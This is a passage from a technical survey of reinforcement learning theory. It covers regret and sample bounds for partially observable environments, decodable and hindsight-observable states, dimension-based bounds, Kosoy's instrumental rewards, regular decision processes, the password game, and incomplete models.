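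A larger m makes the restriction weaker but learning slower. Liu and colleagues prove that some m-step revealing POMDPs with α of at least 1 still take on the order of A^(m−1) episodes to learn, or ten billion for ten actions and m = 11. The test also doesn't detect traps. The two-button trap with a coin inside the environment passes the two-step test because pressing a button shows whether it was the good one. The learning theorem still holds in this case because the damage lasts only until the next episode.

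### Learning by optimistic maximum likelihood

Liu and colleagues' algorithm, OMLE, combines UCRL2's optimism with maximum likelihood, the method of preferring models that give high probability to the data. For one-step revealing POMDPs it works as follows:

1. Start with the set of all POMDPs that have the right numbers of states, actions and observations and a score of at least α.
2. Find the model in the set, and the policy for it, with the highest expected reward.
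3. Run that policy for one episode and record the actions and observations.
4. For each model, add up the logarithms of the probabilities it gives to all recorded episodes. Keep the models from the starting set whose total is within β of the highest total that any POMDP of this size achieves. Go back to step 2.

The tolerance β is of order H(S²A + SO) times a logarithm, where H(S²A + SO) is roughly the number of unknown probabilities over an episode of H steps. With this choice, the true model stays in the set throughout with probability at least 1−δ.

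As long as it does, optimism works as in UCRL2. If the agent earns less than the best policy would, the chosen model must have mispredicted what would happen under the chosen policy. The likelihood test limits such errors, but only for policies the agent has already run. Over all earlier episodes, the squared prediction errors of any model that passes the test add up to at most order β. This limit doesn't help in the combination lock, where a model with the wrong combination can fit every past episode and still be wrong about the next sequence.

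Revealing observations close the gap between old and new policies. With the 80% sensor, the probability q that the next reading is "clear" equals 0.2 + 0.6b, where b is the belief that the channel is clear. Therefore b = (q − 0.2)/0.6, and the agent can use its prediction of the next reading in place of a belief about the hidden state of the channel. An error of 0.01 in q becomes an error of 0.017 in b. With a 51% sensor, the divisor is 0.02, so the same error in q becomes an error of 0.5 in b.

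The general proof does this with observable operators, one matrix for each action a and observation o:

B(o,a) = Z · Tₐ · diag(Z(o|·)) · Z⁺.

The matrices apply from right to left. Z⁺, the pseudoinverse of Z, recovers the belief from the predicted observation probabilities. The diagonal matrix then weights each state by its probability of producing o, Tₐ applies the transition probabilities, and Z converts the result into probabilities for the next observation. The probability of a whole episode is a product of such matrices and the policy's action probabilities. Recovering the belief magnifies errors by at most √S/α.

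All these predictions are vectors with only O entries, one for each possible observation. The agent can therefore predict poorly for a new policy only if that policy leads to predictions in a direction that earlier policies hardly explored. An O-dimensional space has few such directions, so accuracy on past policies eventually gives accuracy on the next one, and accurate predictions then give good control. After K episodes, the regret is at most √K times a polynomial in S, A, O, H, 1/α and log(K/δ).

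The theorem covers the number of episodes but not the computation time. Liu and colleagues estimate that a direct search in step 2 can take time exponential in H(S²A + SO), which is 40,000 for a problem with 10 states, 100 observations, 10 actions and 20 steps per episode.

The user also has to supply S and α, and a wrong value may go unnoticed. If the data rule out every model with a score of at least α, the set in step 4 becomes empty, which clearly shows that the assumption was false. But in the lock example, this may never happen. As long as all the agent's attempts fail, a model in which the good state is easy to see but impossible to reach passes the test and fits the data. The agent can then conclude that no reward exists. So a good fit to past data does not show that an environment is revealing. The evidence has to come from elsewhere, such as calibrating the sensor in known states.

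### How good the bounds are

Liu and colleagues had shown only that the number of episodes must grow at least like 1/α, while their upper bound grew faster. Chen, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Lower Bounds for Learning in Revealing POMDPs*, settled the question. They measure α with a different norm, which also gives 2ε for the two-state sensor, and scale the total reward of an episode to at most 1. For one-step revealing POMDPs, they prove that OMLE's regret is at most of order

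√(S²·O²·A·(1 + SA/O)·H³·K) / α

up to logarithmic factors. They also prove that for every algorithm there is a revealing POMDP with regret of order √(S·√O·A·H·K)/α, unless the agent does better by trying action sequences blindly. Both bounds grow like √K/α, so neither dependence can improve, but they differ widely in S, O and H.

Suppose the problem has the same 10 states, 100 observations, 10 actions and 20 steps, and α = 0.01, which corresponds to a sensor that is right 50.5% of the time. If the unspecified constants and logarithms are set to 1, the upper bound falls below the trivial value K only after 1.6 × 10¹⁵ episodes, while the lower bound is consistent with useful learning after about 200 million. With a fairly good sensor, at α = 0.6, the upper bound still falls below K only after 440 billion episodes. That guarantee is too weak to use in this example, though the true difficulty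 may be far smaller.

The factor √O comes from a statistical problem called uniformity testing. Detecting that a die with O faces is slightly unfair, without knowing which faces come up too often, takes a number of rolls that grows like √O. Chen and colleagues build such a test into their lock, where the good state differs from the bad one only by a slight bias across a huge range of observations. Merging similar observations would lower O but can also lower α, so a coarser sensor isn't necessarily easier to learn from.

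The limit is harsher for multi-step revealing POMDPs. Their regret must grow at least like K^(2/3), unless it is exponential in H, because informative actions may yield little reward. In the corridor, if all the reward lies at the right end, every step left to check the position reduces the agent's reward. Chen and colleagues construct a lock with an extra action that gives a hint about the hidden state but ends the episode without reward. If the agent uses n episodes to gather information, it loses about n in reward, plus about 1/√n in each of the other episodes. The total, n + K/√n, is smallest when n is about K^(2/3). Over a million episodes, regret would be around 10,000, compared with 1,000 under √K growth, before other factors. Chen and colleagues suggest that √K might be achievable again if every sequence of actions had to reveal something.

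### Planning from a short window

Informative observations also make planning easier, because an agent can forget old observations. Suppose two agents watch a channel that never switches, one starting with a belief of 0.5 that it is clear and the other with 0.9. Each reading from the 80% sensor multiplies both agents' odds by the same factor. Once they have seen three more "clear" readings than "busy" ones, their beliefs are 0.985 and 0.998, so their starting beliefs hardly matter.

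Golowich and colleagues prove that in every γ-observable POMDP, whatever its transitions, a belief that starts out uniform approaches the correct one. After t steps, the expected ‖·‖₁ distance between the two is at most (1 − γ⁴)ᵗ·S, where S is the number of states. For two states, this bound falls below 0.01 after 39 steps with an 80% accurate sensor, 3,309 steps at 60% accuracy and 33 million at 51%. They also prove a bound that is better for weak sensors, in which the number of steps grows like 1/γ² with a larger logarithmic factor.

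The planner therefore keeps only the last L actions and observations. It pretends that the belief was uniform L steps ago, computes the current belief from the window, and treats the window itself as the state of an MDP. An ordinary MDP algorithm then finds a policy for it. There are (OA)^L possible windows, so the running time to get within g of the best reward is

H·(OA)^(C·log(SH/g)/γ⁴)

for some constant C. Computer scientists call this quasi-polynomial, because the exponent grows only with the logarithm of the problem's size. Under the Exponential Time Hypothesis, no polynomial-time algorithm exists even for a fixed γ. Quasi-polynomial time can still be enormous. With two actions and two observations, a 39-step window has about 3 × 10²³ possible values, and for a problem with only two hidden states it would be much easier to round the belief to a grid.

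When the model is unknown, the agent has to learn the transitions between windows, which requires visiting every reachable hidden state without seeing which one it is in. In *Learning in Observable POMDPs, without Computationally Intractable Oracles*, Golowich, Moitra and Rohatgi guide exploration by whole distributions of observations, because a single state might produce every possible observation. Their algorithm picks a small set of policies, called a barycentric spanner, whose observation distributions can be combined with bounded weights to give that of any other policy. Because distinct beliefs lead to distinct observation distributions, these few policies together also reach the hidden states.

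For step h, the agent uses such policies to reach varied states L steps earlier, then acts at random and records which observation follows each window. Unlike OMLE, the algorithm doesn't search all plausible POMDPs for the most promising one. But it needs a quasi-polynomial number of episodes as well as quasi-polynomial time, and the paper leaves open whether a polynomial number is enough.

The condition excludes problems in which the agent sees a fact once and needs it much later. If a robot reads a door code at the start and nothing it sees on the way depends on the code, then γ = 0 and the condition fails. The failure is visible when predictions keep improving as the window gets longer. A finite memory could still hold the code, which is the idea behind regular decision processes.

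### Decodable states

In a block MDP, each observation can come from only one hidden state, so the observations determine the state completely. A robot's camera may produce millions of different images of a room, but each image belongs to only one room. In this case γ = 1, because beliefs about different rooms put their probability on different images. However, α can be as low as 1/√O, or 0.001 for a million images, because the smallest singular value also drops when a state spreads its probability over many observations. A low α therefore does not always mean that a sensor is bad. For large observation spaces, γ or the norm that Chen and colleagues use is a better measure.

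The block MDP assumption fails if two rooms can produce the same image. An m-step decodable POMDP allows this as long as the last m steps of history determine the state. For example, the robot may know which room it is in from the door it came through. Multi-step revealing conditions instead concern what the next m steps will show. The robot with the door code can recall the code from a long enough history, and an observer could infer it from what happens when the robot types it in.

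The agent still has to find the decoder, the function that maps images to rooms. If there are few hidden states, the number of episodes needs to grow only with the logarithm of the number of candidate decoders. Amortila, Foster and colleagues show in *Reinforcement Learning under Latent Dynamics* that logarithmic growth can be too little when the hidden state space is large, even if the agent knows the hidden dynamics exactly. In their example, each episode begins at the root of one of N binary trees, and the agent gets a reward only if it walks to the leaf whose number matches the tree's. Each observation shows a tree number shifted by an unknown amount, so there are N candidate decoders. The agent needs on the order of N/log N episodes to find the shift, because a wrong guess earns no reward and rules out very little. Learning therefore depends on whether the hidden dynamics are simple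 enough, as well as on whether a decoder exists.

### Seeing the state later, or in part

Some agents find out afterwards what state they were in. Engineers can train a robot in a room full of motion-capture cameras and then deploy it with a cheap one, and a data centre learns how long a job takes once the job ends. Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2023), in *Learning in POMDPs is Sample-Efficient with Hindsight Observability*, study POMDPs whose hidden states become visible after each training episode. Their algorithm counts how often each hidden state led to each observation and each next state. It adds a bonus to the reward of rarely visited states, so that the agent explores, and then passes the estimated model to a planner. It gets within g of the best reward after about

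(S·O·H⁵ + S·A·H⁴)/g²

episodes, up to logarithmic factors, when each step's reward is between 0 and 1.

This bound doesn't depend on α or γ, so it also covers the combination lock. After a failed attempt, the agent sees where it left the right path. In the example with 10 states and 100 observations, the bound for getting within 1% of the maximum total reward is about 80 billion episodes, with constants and logarithms again set to 1. Chen and colleagues' bound for learning without hindsight is 44 trillion for α = 0.6. The planner still has to solve a POMDP, which can be infeasible. The method also works only if someone can label the true past states during training.

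A weaker kind of feedback gives the agent extra observations of the states it visited, but not the states themselves, somewhat like reloading a saved game. In *Sample-Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Multiple Observations In Hindsight*, Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023) prove that this doesn't help with the combination lock, because the extra observations are uninformative too. It does help with the sensor that confuses a half-busy channel with an even mixture of clear and busy. Two independent readings from the same state are both "clear" with probability 0.25 if the channel is half busy, and 0.41 for the mixture. With enough extra readings, the agent can learn efficiently if every two states have sufficiently different observation probabilities. However, it can use the extra readings only for learning, and must still act on one reading per step.

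Shi and colleagues proved that looking up only part of the state can leave learning exponentially hard, but they also identify two cases in which looking up part of it is enough. In the first, the agent also receives noisy information about the components it did not look up. This makes the problem a special case of the two-step revealing condition, yet the regret grows only like √K. That fits with Chen and colleagues' suggestion, because the extra information arrives whatever the agent does. In the second, the components change independently of one another and the agent may adapt its choice of what to look up only in restricted ways. Two radio channels with a common source of interference would break the independence assumption, because their conditions would be correlated even after accounting for the agent's own actions.

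### Describing the state by its predictions

A predictive state representation (PSR) describes the agent's situation by the probabilities of a few future events, such as "if I press the button twice, I will see green both times", instead of by hidden states. These events are called core tests, and the probability of any other future event must be a fixed linear function of their probabilities. In the channel example, q, the probability that the next reading is "clear", can describe the situation in place of the belief b. Observable operators work in the same way, updating one vector of predictions to the next.

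Every finite POMDP can be written as a PSR, even the combination lock, so being a PSR is not enough for fast learning. Small errors in the core predictions must also not grow too much as the agent updates them. Guo and colleagues describe one version of this requirement, called B-stability, which revealing and decodable POMDPs both satisfy. Chen and colleagues prove their regret bound for a class of stable PSRs and then apply it to revealing POMDPs.

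Whether a small PSR exists depends on the rank of a table with a row for each possible future event, a column for each history, and the event's probability given that history in each cell. The rank is the number of core tests needed, and for a POMDP it is at most S. If the rank keeps rising as longer histories and events are added, no small set of predictions is enough. But an agent can estimate only the part of the table it has visited, so, like OMLE, it can miss structure that it would reach only through a sequence of actions it hasn't tried.

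### Learning without resets

All the learning bounds in this section so far assume episodes. If an agent never restarts, its early mistakes can affect all its later rewards, and errors in its belief carry over from one step to the next. The natural benchmark in this setting is ρ*, the highest long-run average reward, as for UCRL2.

Results for this case rest on stronger assumptions. Liu and colleagues describe a 2005 algorithm that needs no resets, but the amount of data it needs grows exponentially with a certain horizon time. They report that later methods assume that the agent estimates beliefs and transitions successfully, that different models are easy to tell apart, or that every state is easy to reach. Two recent papers instead assume that the agent knows its sensor and has to learn only the transitions. *Efficient Learning of POMDPs with Known Observation Model in Average-Reward Setting*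 (2024) presents an algorithm that divides one long run into phases. In each phase, the algorithm follows UCRL2's approach, and a planning oracle supplies the policy for the most optimistic POMDP in the confidence region. The agent's losses come from errors in its transition estimates and in the beliefs it computes from them. *Achieving Õ(√T) Regret in Average-Reward POMDPs with Known Observation Models* (2025) gives an algorithm with regret of order √T over T steps, up to logarithmic factors.

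An agent that knows its sensor's accuracy can estimate hidden transition probabilities from the readings. Suppose a channel switches between clear and busy with the same unknown probability s in both directions. Two consecutive readings from the 80% sensor agree with probability 0.68 if the channel stays the same and 0.32 if it switches, so the overall probability of agreement is 0.68 − 0.36·s. If 64.4% of consecutive readings agree, then s is about 0.1. The factor 0.36 is the square of the sensor's score, 0.6. A 51% sensor has a score of only 0.02, so any error in the measured agreement rate would be 2,500 times as large in the estimate of s.

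In this example, the observations can also reveal a wrong assumption about the sensor. A sensor that is right 80% of the time must read "clear" between 20% and 80% of the time in the long run, whatever the channel does. A long-run rate of 90% would therefore prove the agent's assumption wrong, but a rate of 60% wouldn't show whether it is right. Neither of these two papers covers an agent that must learn how its sensor behaves along with the transitions.

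The 2026 results of Zamir and colleagues apply only when the agent sees the state, and even for that case they describe learning without resets as much less well understood than episodic learning. Their lower bound also applies when the state is hidden, because every MDP is also a POMDP. An agent that can't see the state and doesn't know the bias span therefore incurs the same extra regret as in an MDP, plus any regret that partial observability adds.

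## Restricting the shape of the state space and the memory needed

Observability conditions restrict an agent's sensors. A theorist can also restrict the states themselves, for example by requiring that nearby states behave alike or that a finite memory is enough to compute the current state. Some of these restrictions are geometric, but Kosoy's agenda and the essays that develop it don't define "geometric constraint" as a technical term. The most direct reading of the phrase is a continuous model on a compact space. In her essays, Kosoy instead measures the dimension of a set of hypotheses or represents states as points of a polytope (a shape with flat sides, such as a cube).

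### Covering a continuous state space

Suppose a robot's state is its position on a one-metre track. It has infinitely many possible positions, so UCRL2's bound is infinite. But if the robot's actions have almost the same results at positions a centimetre apart, it can treat each centimetre as one state and has only 100 states to learn.

This works because the track is compact, meaning roughly that finitely many regions of any chosen width cover it, which would not be true of an endless track. The environment must also be continuous, meaning that a small change of state causes only a small change in the reward and in the probabilities of what happens next. A ball balanced on the ridge of a roof is not continuous in this sense, since a tiny push decides which side it falls down. On a compact space, a continuous function is uniformly continuous, so one region width gives the required accuracy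 everywhere.

Continuity alone doesn't determine how narrow the regions must be. Suppose, more strongly, that moving the state by a distance ε changes the reward and the next-state probabilities by at most a fixed multiple of ε. In d dimensions, the number of regions grows like (1/ε)ᵈ. Treating regions as states costs about ε per step, or ε·T in total, and UCRL2's regret adds about √T/εᵈ, leaving out other factors. The sum is smallest when ε is T^(−1/(2d+2)), which gives a regret of order

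T^((2d+1)/(2d+2)).

With the constants set to 1, reaching an average regret of 0.01 takes 10⁸ steps in one dimension, 10¹⁶ in three and 10⁴⁴ in ten. The guarantee no longer depends on the number of states, but the data needed grow exponentially with the dimension. The calculation is also approximate, because a region is not quite a Markov state: what happens next depends slightly on where in the region the robot is. One way to handle this is to let an imagined opponent choose the position within the region, which makes the model an incomplete one.

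Equal regions also waste effort on unimportant parts of the space. *Bandits and Experts in Metric Spaces* (Kleinberg, Slivkins and Upfal, 2013) studies a simpler problem without states, in which the agent picks an action from a continuous space. Its zooming algorithm uses finer regions around actions that look promising, which helps when good actions fill only a small part of the space.

The belief states of a finite POMDP also form a compact space. This space is a line segment for two hidden states and has nine dimensions for ten, so the number of regions then grows like (1/ε)⁹. However, an agent that doesn't know the model can't compute which region its belief is in. Compactness doesn't exclude traps either, since a track can have a pit at one end.

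### Dimensions of a hypothesis class

The agent needs to learn every region separately only if the regions have nothing in common. If the robot's wheels slip with the same unknown probability p everywhere, every step gives information about p, so the number of positions hardly matters for learning.

*Model-based Reinforcement Learning and the Eluder Dimension* (Osband and Van Roy, 2014) uses this idea to prove a regret bound of order √(d_K·d_E·T), up to logarithmic factors. The Kolmogorov dimension d_K is roughly the number of unknown parameters. The eluder dimension d_E measures how long the agent can keep meeting situations whose outcomes its past data don't determine. The bound assumes that the agent learns in episodes. In *Dimensional regret without resets*, Kosoy adapts the technique to a single uninterrupted run, but only for finitely many states and actions.

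A hypothesis f in Kosoy's theorem gives the probabilities f(x) of the next states after each pair x of a state and an action. Let N(ε) be the smallest number of hypotheses such that every hypothesis in the class is within ε of one of them at every x. The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension is

D_MB = lim sup ln N(ε) / ln(1/ε) as ε → 0.

For the slipping robot, N(ε) grows like 1/ε, so the dimension is 1. With two independent unknown probabilities, it would be 2. A finite class has dimension 0, because N(ε) stops growing as ε shrinks. The dimension need not be a whole number. If every base-3 digit of p must be 0 or 2, each extra digit doubles the number of candidates and makes them three times as precise, so the dimension is ln 2/ln 3, or about 0.63.

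The Russo–Van Roy–Osband (RVO) dimension, Kosoy's version of the eluder dimension, concerns how well past data determine new cases. A pair x depends on a list of earlier pairs if any two hypotheses whose squared differences on the list add up to at most 1 also have a squared difference of at most 1 at x. The RVO dimension D_RVO is the length of the longest sequence in which no pair depends on the pairs before it, with the scales of the differences chosen to maximize that length. Kosoy proves that it is at most S·A, and at most N(N−1)/2 for a class of N hypotheses.

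Her theorem also uses a local dimension, D_loc, which is the number of linearly independent vectors among the possible values of f(x) at a single x. It is at most S and at most N. As γ approaches 1, the Bayesian regret is at most of order

τ · D_loc · √((D_MB + 1) · D_RVO · (1−γ) · ln(1/(1−γ))),

where τ is the largest bias span of any hypothesis in the class.

As in delegative reinforcement learning, the algorithm acts on one sampled hypothesis at a time. The proof compares the true hypothesis with the set of hypotheses that fit the data so far. The bound depends on D_MB because this set must be wide enough to contain the true hypothesis with high probability, and the required width grows with ln N(ε). D_RVO limits how often two members of the set can still disagree strongly about what happens next.

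With ten hypotheses, D_MB is 0, D_RVO is at most 45 and D_loc is at most 10. If τ is 10 and the unspecified constant is 1, the expression falls below the trivial value of 1 at a horizon of about 7 million steps, whether the environment has a hundred states or 2¹⁰⁰. This horizon is only a rough indication, because the theorem describes the limit as γ approaches 1 and omits terms that may matter before that limit.

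For infinite classes, the definition of D_RVO can make the bound much worse. If every pair uses the same scale, the slipping robot has an RVO dimension of 1, because two values of p that agree at one pair agree at all of them. But Kosoy's definition allows a different scale for each pair. Suppose the scales make the squared difference at each pair in a sequence three times as large as at the previous pair. Then two values of p can nearly agree on all the earlier pairs and still disagree at the next. The sequence can run through every pair, so D_RVO is S·A even though the robot has only one number to learn. That seems to be a weakness of the definition, since the learning problem is easy. Kosoy lists a closer study of this dimension among the possible improvements.

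The local dimension, D_loc, can be large when many parts of the state change at once. If twenty yes/no cells all change in the same step, there are about a million possible next states, and D_loc can be that large too. Kosoy replaces each step with twenty smaller ones that decide the cells one at a time. Each small step has only two possible results, so D_loc is at most 2, but the run is twenty times as long.

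The bound also requires τ to be finite, which is possible only if, under each hypothesis, every state has the same long-run value. This condition is stronger than forbidding actions that lower the expected value. For example, the theorem excludes a fair gamble that leaves the agent earning either 0.4 or 0.6 per step forever, even though it doesn't lower the expected value. The theorem also excludes a class in which recovering from a mistake takes 1/p steps and p can be arbitrarily small.

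A prior that strongly favours the truth doesn't improve this bound. Kosoy's *Entropic Regret I* gives a bound for deterministic environments that does depend on the entropy of the prior, but without resets it shrinks only like the cube root of 1−γ. At a horizon of a million steps, the cube root is 0.01, while the square root is 0.001, before other factors.

In *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, Kosoy proposes another way to allow infinitely many states. In a foreground MDP, the state has a background part that changes independently of the agent and a foreground part that the agent can influence. For a delivery robot, the date and the weather are background, and its position and battery charge are foreground. The date never returns to an earlier value, so the whole process has infinite diameter. However, the robot can't affect the date, so a regret bound should only need a finite diameter for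 the foreground. Kosoy poses this as a research problem and doesn't prove such a bound.

It is also unclear whether these are the right dimensions. In binary classification, the Vapnik–Chervonenkis dimension of a class determines the worst-case amount of data needed to learn it. Kosoy notes that the eluder-type bounds for reinforcement learning have no matching lower bounds, so a better measure might exist. A note added to the agenda credits Foster and colleagues with significant progress on this problem.

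### Rewards that no experiment can reveal

All these bounds assume that the agent knows what reward it receives. An agent may instead care about something it can't see directly, such as whether a donation saved someone's life in another country. Kosoy shows in *Reinforcement learning with imperceptible rewards* (2019) that the obvious model for this, a POMDP whose reward depends on the hidden state, is too general to learn, even without traps.

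In her example, the agent has two actions and always sees the same observation. Under one hypothesis, the first action leads to a state with reward 1 and the second to a state with reward 0. Under the other, the rewards are swapped. The agent can change its action at any step, so no mistake is permanent. But it never learns which hypothesis is true, so under one of them it loses at least 1/2 per step on average, as in the two-button trap.

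Replacing the hidden reward with its expected value preserves expected utility but changes the benchmark for regret, which hides the problem without solving it. If the hypotheses are equally likely, both actions have an expected reward of 1/2 at every step, so every policy looks optimal, with zero regret. Measured against an agent that knows the true hypothesis, every policy has an average regret of 1/2.

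Kosoy's solution attaches rewards only to differences that the agent could detect. An instrumental state describes an environment by what would happen in every possible experiment on it. A one-step instrumental state gives the probability of each observation after each action. An n-step instrumental state also gives the (n−1)-step instrumental state that follows each possible first action and observation. No experiment can distinguish two hidden states with the same instrumental state, so they must have the same reward.

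Suppose a box has two levers, each of which either lights a lamp or doesn't, and the agent can pull only one. The one-step instrumental state is a pair (p, q), where p and q are the probabilities that the left and right levers would light the lamp. The possible pairs form a square. Its centre, (½, ½), is an equal mixture of "both levers work" and "neither works", and also an equal mixture of "only the left works" and "only the right works". The agent can't tell these mixtures apart because it can pull only one lever. This is why the instrumental states generally form a polytope and not a simplex. A simplex is the shape formed by the probability distributions over a list of separate states. With a single lever, the square would become a line segment, which is a simplex.

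Kosoy therefore requires the reward function to be continuous and affine (the reward of a mixture is the corresponding average of rewards). The rule "1 if both levers work, otherwise 0" does not meet this requirement, because it gives the centre of the square a reward of ½ under one description and 0 under the other. The average of p and q does, and an agent can estimate it by tossing a coin to choose a lever and recording 1 if the lamp lights.

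She proves that this holds in general. For every continuous affine reward function, there is an experiment that ends with probability 1 and whose average score equals the reward of the state it started in. Conversely, every such experiment with a bounded score defines a continuous affine reward function. Continuity matters when instrumental states describe infinitely many future steps. The space of these states is still compact, and a continuous reward can depend only slightly on what would happen far in the future.

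The experiment can reduce the agent's reward, which slows learning. Kosoy imagines an agent that makes paperclips inside a box by moving levers. It can open a shutter to look, but this makes the machinery move chaotically and ruins the paperclips. As a rough calculation, if the agent performs n experiments over a horizon of h steps and each loses a fixed amount of reward, it loses about n/h from the experiments and 1/√n from errors in its estimates. The total is smallest when n is about h^(2/3), which gives a regret of order h^(−1/3), or (1−γ)^(1/3).

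Kosoy's regret bound covers a simpler case than a POMDP. The agent sees every state of a finite MDP without traps, but the states are only labels, and their rewards depend on the unknown transition probabilities. For example, a robot that has to sort gold and silver balls by weight can see which balls are gold, but must do an experiment to find out whether gold is heavier. As γ approaches 1, the main term of the bound depends on the bias span, the expected time needed to estimate a reward, and the Minkowski–Bouligand and RVO dimensions of the set of possible reward functions. A second term has the same form as the bound for visible rewards and shrinks faster, but it may still be large in practice because it contains the dimensions of the set of transition functions.

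The reward may also depend on the history, but then the agent must remember the history to estimate the reward. Kosoy left the POMDP case for later. The assumption of no traps also excludes the agent's own destruction. For example, a bodyguard robot may have to block a bullet and be destroyed, and it could not then check whether the person survived. Kosoy suggests combining instrumental rewards with delegation to an advisor for such cases.

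### Environments that need only a finite memory

A regular decision process (RDP) has a finite set of states, and the agent can compute the current state from its history using a finite memory. The first observation determines the initial state. After that, the current state s and the action a give the probabilities of the next observation o, and s, a and o together determine the next state. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* calls this model a unifilar MDP but points out in a later note that the literature already had a name for it.

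Suppose a machine has buttons for "press", "wait" and "collect", and "collect" gives a reward only if the agent has chosen "press" an even number of times. Two memory states are enough to track whether that number is even or odd. No fixed-length window of recent actions is enough, because the agent may have waited for longer than the window since its last press. The task of the robot that reads a door code and needs it much later is also an RDP, with a separate memory state for each possible code at each stage of the journey.

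The radio channel with a sensor that is right 80% of the time is not an RDP, because no finite memory can distinguish its infinitely many belief states. For the same reason, a mixture of two finite MDPs is usually not an RDP. The restriction excludes many simple cases of uncertainty about the model, but it removes the planning difficulty of POMDPs, because an agent that knows the RDP always knows the current state and can plan as in an ordinary MDP.

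But the agent doesn't know the rule for updating its memory, and there are too many possible rules to consider separately. With ten states, ten actions and a hundred observations, the rule is a table with 10,000 entries, each of which can be any of the ten states, so there are 10^10,000 possible tables. Ortner and colleagues proved a regret bound for agents that must choose among possible representations of the state. Kosoy observes that this bound grows with the number of representations, which makes it extremely weak here. She asks for a bound that depends only on the number of states, the number of actions and the diameter.

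Ronca and De Giacomo (2021), in *Efficient PAC Reinforcement Learning in Regular Decision Processes*, proved that an agent can find a near-optimal policy with high probability, using data and computation polynomial in several parameters of the process. They build on methods for learning probabilistic automata. These methods assign two histories to the same state if both lead to the same futures with the same probabilities. In the machine example, an agent would group all histories with an even number of presses because "collect" yields a reward after each of them. Once the agent has recovered the states, the problem becomes an ordinary MDP.

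The agent can compare futures only for histories it has seen often enough. Ronca and De Giacomo therefore assume that an agent choosing its actions uniformly at random has a high probability of reaching every state. Kosoy calls this condition a useful starting point but says it is clearly not general enough. For example, a random policy would almost never assemble a bicycle, so an environment with a state in which the bicycle is finished would violate the condition.

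Some assumption of this kind is necessary because the hidden combination lock is an RDP. An agent that knew the combination could compute from its own actions whether it was still in the good state. A small memory therefore makes planning easy but doesn't make learning fast. In a lock with twenty steps and two actions, a random policy has about a one in a million chance of staying in the good state to the end. A bound that is polynomial in the inverse of that probability still allows a very long search.

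*Markov Abstractions for PAC Reinforcement Learning in Non-Markov Decision Processes* (2022) studies environments in which a function maps histories to finitely many states without losing information about the dynamics. These include RDPs and those POMDPs in which the agent can reach only finitely many beliefs. The paper uses one algorithm to learn the map and a separate one to learn to act using the resulting states. The combination has a guarantee if both algorithms do, but this still depends on the first algorithm's data covering enough of the environment to learn the map.

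### Short descriptions and the password game

An environment made of simple, independent parts can have a huge number of states and still be easy to describe. Twenty independent objects with ten states each have 10²⁰ joint states, but twenty short tables describe them completely. Kosoy therefore looks for languages in which a short description also makes planning easy. One candidate, compositional polytope-MDPs, builds large models by combining parts that don't interact and by nesting fast processes inside slow ones. According to *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, an agent can compute the optimal policy in time polynomial in the length of the description. Kosoy lists proving regret bounds for this language as future work.

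For learning, one might hope for a regret bound of the form

K^α · τ^β · T^δ with δ < 1,

where K is the length of the environment's shortest description, τ is now its diameter, and α and β are constants. The hope is reasonable because K measures how much information the agent has to learn, and Russo and Van Roy had proved a bound for bandits that grows with the square root of the prior's entropy, another measure of that information.

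Kosoy's password game shows that no such bound is possible. With 20 binary digits, the game has 1,048,576 states, one for each string the agent may have typed so far, plus one that gives a reward of 1 per step. But its description consists of only the rules and the 20 digits, and an agent that knew the password could get from any state to any other in at most 39 steps.

If all passwords are equally likely, an agent that doesn't know the right one needs about 524,000 attempts on average, or 10.5 million steps at one digit per step. The password contains only 20 bits of information, but the first wrong attempt rules out just one possibility in a million and so provides about 0.0000014 bits.

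Suppose the hoped-for bound has α = β = 1 and δ = ½, and K and τ equal the number of digits. After a quarter of all possible attempts, about 5.2 million steps, the agent has a 75% chance of not having found the password. Its expected regret is therefore at least 3.9 million, but the bound is only about 920,000. With 40 digits, the regret at the same stage is about 1,500 times the bound. A larger constant or larger exponents would still lead to a contradiction for longer passwords, because the search time grows exponentially with the number of digits while K and τ grow only linearly.

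The RVO dimension reflects the difficulty. Any two passwords that the agent hasn't tried imply the same results for every attempt so far, but different results for the next attempt if it is one of the two. The agent can face about a million such cases in a row, so D_RVO is about a million. The Minkowski–Bouligand dimension is 0 because the number of hypotheses is finite, but the RVO dimension makes a dimension-based bound large in this example, which avoids the contradiction.

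Treating the game as an RDP with few visible outcomes doesn't help either. If the agent sees only whether a completed password was accepted, the memory needs to record just the number of digits typed and whether they were all correct, so forty states are enough, but the search still takes as long.

Kosoy's proposed repair treats the password as irreducible chance that no agent could infer. The benchmark policy then isn't given the password in advance either, as with the coin toss in the two-button trap, so an agent that searches efficiently has no regret. But treating everything the agent doesn't know as chance would make any regret disappear, so the repair needs a principled way to separate what the agent should learn from what it can only guess.

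For this, Kosoy turns to algorithmic statistics. Any string can be written as a program together with its input. Among all the ways of doing this whose total length is within c bits of the shortest possible description, the length of the shortest program is called the string's sophistication. It measures the structured part of the information, and the rest counts as random. In the password game, the program contains the rules and the input is the password. The proposed bound is

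P^α · 2^(η·(K + c − P)) · τ^β · T^δ,

where P is the sophistication of the environment's description and η is another constant. Structure enters through a power of P, while each random bit multiplies the bound by 2^η. With η = 1, twenty random digits contribute a factor of about a million, which is roughly how long the search takes. If the password were twenty zeros, its description would be much shorter and the factor would nearly vanish. The bound would then require the agent to find the password quickly, for example by trying simple passwords first.

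The result depends on the allowance c, since a larger c lets more of the structure count as random. Kosoy suggests setting c to about the logarithm of K but leaves the choice open. She hopes the whole formula holds but does not present it as a theorem.

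## Leaving part of the environment unspecified: incomplete models

Kosoy's incomplete models are non-empty convex sets of environments, any of which may be the true one. They let a simple hypothesis be true of a complicated world. In her 2018 programme, she judges an agent by its worst result within the set. This is a lower standard than ordinary regret, and critics doubt that the resulting guarantees are strong enough.

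### A set of environments as one hypothesis

Let U(μ, π) be the expected discounted reward of policy π in environment μ, on a scale from 0 to 1. The value of π under an incomplete model Φ is

V(Φ, π) = min U(μ, π) over all μ in Φ.

Each policy is evaluated as if an opponent who knows it picks the worst environment for it from Φ. Convexity means that if Φ contains two environments, it also contains every mixture of them, in which one of the two is chosen at random at the start and used throughout. Requiring convexity does not change the worst-case value, because the expected reward in a mixture is a weighted average of the expected rewards in the two environments and can't be below the lower one.

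If Φ contains only one environment, it is an ordinary hypothesis. If it contains every environment, it is certainly true but useless, because some environment never gives any reward, so every policy has a value of 0. Adding environments to Φ makes the model more likely to be true but can only lower the value of each policy.

If a single incomplete model contains both environments of the two-button trap, the benchmark is only 1/2, the value that a coin toss guarantees. An agent that tosses a coin therefore has zero regret. It can still fall into the trap, but its regret is no longer measured against an agent that avoids it.

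### Predicting a sequence that is only half known

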